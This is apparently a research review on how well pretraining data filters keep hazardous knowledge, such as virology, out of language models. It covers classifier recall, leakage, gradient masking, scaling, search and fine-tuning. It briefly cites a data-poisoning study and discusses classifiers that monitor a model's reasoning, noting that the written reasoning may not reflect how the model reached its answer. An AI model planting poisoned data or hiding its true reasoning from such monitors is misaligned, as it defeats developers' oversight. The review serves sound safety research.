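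The limit is too high if recall falls as the corpus gets broader. A classifier tuned on English educational pages will have to handle other languages, scanned documents and computer code in a frontier corpus. A drop in recall from 95% to 90% would lower the limit from 400 to 100. Developers can check for this without training any models by hand-labelling a sample of the frontier corpus, but confirming very high recall takes many labels. To be 95% confident that recall exceeds 99.9%, they would need a sample of about 3,000 forget-domain documents in which the classifier missed none.

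### Experiments with labelling errors

Rathi and Radford tested how much a classifier's mistakes matter by adding more of them. They took the labels from their best classifier, flipped a random share r of them in both directions, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The classifier's accuracy, a, was 0.89, so the total error rate was

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when errors were rare, and had less effect as they became common. The limit above falls in a similar way, dropping to a quarter when the leaked share doubles.

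Since the best classifier starts at 11%, a better one might be much more effective than any filter in the study. In support of this, Rathi and Radford found that better classifiers made better filters when each was set to remove 20% of tokens. In a related experiment, classifiers that learned from sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than those that learned from token labels, but the models trained on the data they filtered scaled worse.

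Random flips are an easy test in one respect, because real errors tend to cluster, for example in documents that use unusual terminology. If a classifier misses an entire subtopic, the model can learn that subtopic as if there were no filter, even if the classifier's average recall is 95%.

One remedy for a poor classifier is to filter more aggressively. In another set of models with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens that the filter removed. With enough scale, the stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss on other subjects, though they also made the models worse in general. A strict cutoff removes nearly all of the forget domain and most of the retain domain, but it leaves enough retain text for a large model to learn from. The remedy depends on larger models needing less text to learn a subject, which would also help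 them learn from forget text that the filter misses, so it works only if the cutoff leaves much more retain text than forget text.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns from missed text. They used simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. They then trained a model with their own method, selective gradient masking, in which labelled forget text updates only a small reserved set of parameters that the developer deletes after training.

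In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. The finished 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues divide 965,000 by 144 million to get a leakage rate of 0.7%. The rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

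This is promising for gradient masking, but an ordinary filter has a leakage rate of 100% by definition, because each document it misses trains the whole network. The models were also tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than virology is from cell biology. The experiment's curve relating forget tokens to loss is more useful for filter studies. Measuring this curve on every rung would show directly whether a larger model learns more from each leaked token.

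Shilov and colleagues expect filters to work less well at larger scale. They cite a data poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, a filter would need higher and higher recall as datasets grew to give the same protection. But poisoned documents all contain the same planted pattern, whereas knowledge of virology consists of many facts, and most documents that a filter misses contain only a few of them.

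A developer can also train directly against the forget domain. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step to raise the loss on the most strongly medical documents that their filter had removed. At 1.03 billion parameters, the medical task loss ended up 4.09 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. Such training could offset some of what the model learns from leaked documents, although part of such a large rise may come from suppressed vocabulary.

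### How much a larger model learns from each leaked document

If larger models learn more from each leaked document, the slowdown could shrink with scale as well as level off. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and architectures trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports that Romanian language models with 1.5, 3.2 and 6 billion parameters scored 51.6%, 61.4% and 65.0% on a factual quiz, and that very long training did not bring smaller models up to that level. However, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing steeply up to about 300 and levelling off near 1,000, so a few leaked mentions would usually teach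 a model little. At 95% recall, a fact that appears once in every 100 million tokens leaks 18 times into the 36-billion-token run and 15,000 times into the 30-trillion-token run. The larger model would probably learn it even if it learned no more from each mention, while a fact a thousand times rarer would leak only 15 times. None of these studies compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, so it is unknown how much this would change a hazard gap.

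### Inference from permitted subjects

Even a filter with perfect recall leaves text on neighbouring subjects in the corpus. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter, and how this changes with scale. They cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data. Similarly, the chess models described earlier learned much of how to respond to check from games without any checks. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their filter, which looks for text about medicine even though other text may also improve a model's medical abilities.

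In small models, neighbouring subjects seem to contribute little to the biology knowledge that remains after filtering. Shilov and colleagues tested two filters on Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter raised the slowdown on biology only from 20 to 25, while it raised the slowdown on the neighbouring subjects from about 1.1 to 3.

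A much larger model may learn more from the related data that a filter leaves in. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, the advantage of a broad filter over a narrow one grew with model size, as expected if larger models made better use of related sequences. But the broad filters also removed more viral proteins, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from related sequences.

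In a more extreme example, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on a pool with no images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images, at a rate of 16.6% in one set of runs. Using a safer text encoder, the separate component that interprets the prompt, reduced the rate to 9.6%, so the encoder caused part of the problem. A model can also compose an unsafe image from harmless parts, which is easier than deducing an arbitrary fact about a pathogen. The result is therefore better evidence about abilities that a model can assemble from general skills than about specialist knowledge.

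Rathi and Radford warn of possible U-shaped scaling, in which a filter loses effectiveness beyond some model size. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. They call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters to test this.

They also argue that filters would remain useful even then, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject before it could answer. A classifier that monitors the reasoning would have much more text to examine, which would make it harder to fool.

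This argument is stronger for inference than for leakage. A model that works out an answer from cell biology may write many reasoning steps, but one that memorised the answer from leaked documents can state it directly. The argument also depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer, and on the developer controlling the monitor, which is not the case for open-weight models.

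### Repeated data and the case against quality filters

Frontier developers may eventually have more compute than they can use on new text. They can train on the same text repeatedly, but every filter leaves them with less of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto studied this situation at a smaller scale. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a web crawl of 240 trillion and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often making many passes through the same pool.

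Five standard quality filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the raw text in the smallest pool. At low compute, training on the raw text gave a worse loss than training on any of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the raw text than on all five. The crossover came later on larger pools. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool before raw text overtook the RefinedWeb filter, three passes through a 2-billion-token pool, and ten through a 10-billion-token pool.

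Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto project that, for the whole crawl, raw text will overtake RefinedWeb near 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for current frontier pretraining, which is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach the crossover in almost five years. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both extrapolate the pool size by a factor of 24,000, so the exact figure warrants as much caution as any projected hazard gap.

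The main measure was average loss on three collections of general and educational text. Low-quality pages still contain ordinary English and common facts, which help a model predict such text once it has run out of cleaner pages. The text a hazard filter removes would help the unfiltered model most on the forget-domain test itself, so the result gives no reason to expect the hazard gap to close.

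The study also matters indirectly to hazard filters. When text is scarce, discarding a tenth of the corpus is a bigger loss, and developers may be tempted to loosen the filter. If they also stop filtering for quality, the hazard classifier has to screen far more text. Dropping the study's strictest quality filter, which keeps 2.1% of the crawl, would multiply the text to screen by about 48. The amount of hazardous text that gets through would grow by the same factor if the classifier's recall and the share of hazardous text stayed the same.

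Repetition can also make a minor leak serious. In ten passes through its corpus, a model trains on each leaked document ten times. The unfiltered model gets the same repetition, but it may already have trained on most of the common facts often enough to learn them, so the filtered model has more to gain.

Another experiment suggests that large models can use text that small ones cannot. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto added web documents with their words in random order. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the largest dose. Their explanation is that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". This experiment also measured general loss, but if the same holds for a forget domain, fragments left behind by a filter could help a frontier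 model even if they helped no model in a small-scale study.

### Knowledge added after pretraining

The gaps described so far are mostly between base models without access to search or documents. The public uses post-trained models, often with a search tool and documents in the prompt. Post-training, search and documents can each supply knowledge that the filter removed, so the gap between base models may overstate the gap between the models people use.

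O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt, so the filter had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to understand text about it.

The test probably exaggerates how easily documents can replace knowledge, because the models were given the right abstract and it contained the answer. In a real task, a model may have to decide what to search for, judge which sources are reliable and combine several of them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and the same may be true of language models. They know of no study that has directly tested this by giving search tools to large models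 with and without knowledge of a subject and comparing them on complex tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find the information, the model adds little danger, because a person could use the tool without the model. This argument is reasonable for a single fact on a single page, but weaker for information scattered across many technical papers, where most of the work is finding and combining it.

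Ordinary post-training does not necessarily restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. In *No Safe Dose*, however, later fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points in the image model with the cleanest training data and by 4.4 to 6.0 points in the others, which narrowed the gap between them. The results may differ because each kind of fine-tuning taught different things. Post-training on scientific text, or on answers written by an unfiltered model, could supply missing facts, so developers need to filter that material too.

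O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied abstracts, which filtering alone had not done. However, no defence they tested withstood supplied documents combined with further training on the subject.

The gap could follow a different trend when models can consult documents. Filtering leaves general reading ability intact, and that ability improves with scale, so larger filtered models may get better at using documents to make up for what they don't know. But larger unfiltered models may also get better at choosing and interpreting sources. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving both models at each scale the same tasks with and without a search tool, once the models are large enough to use one.
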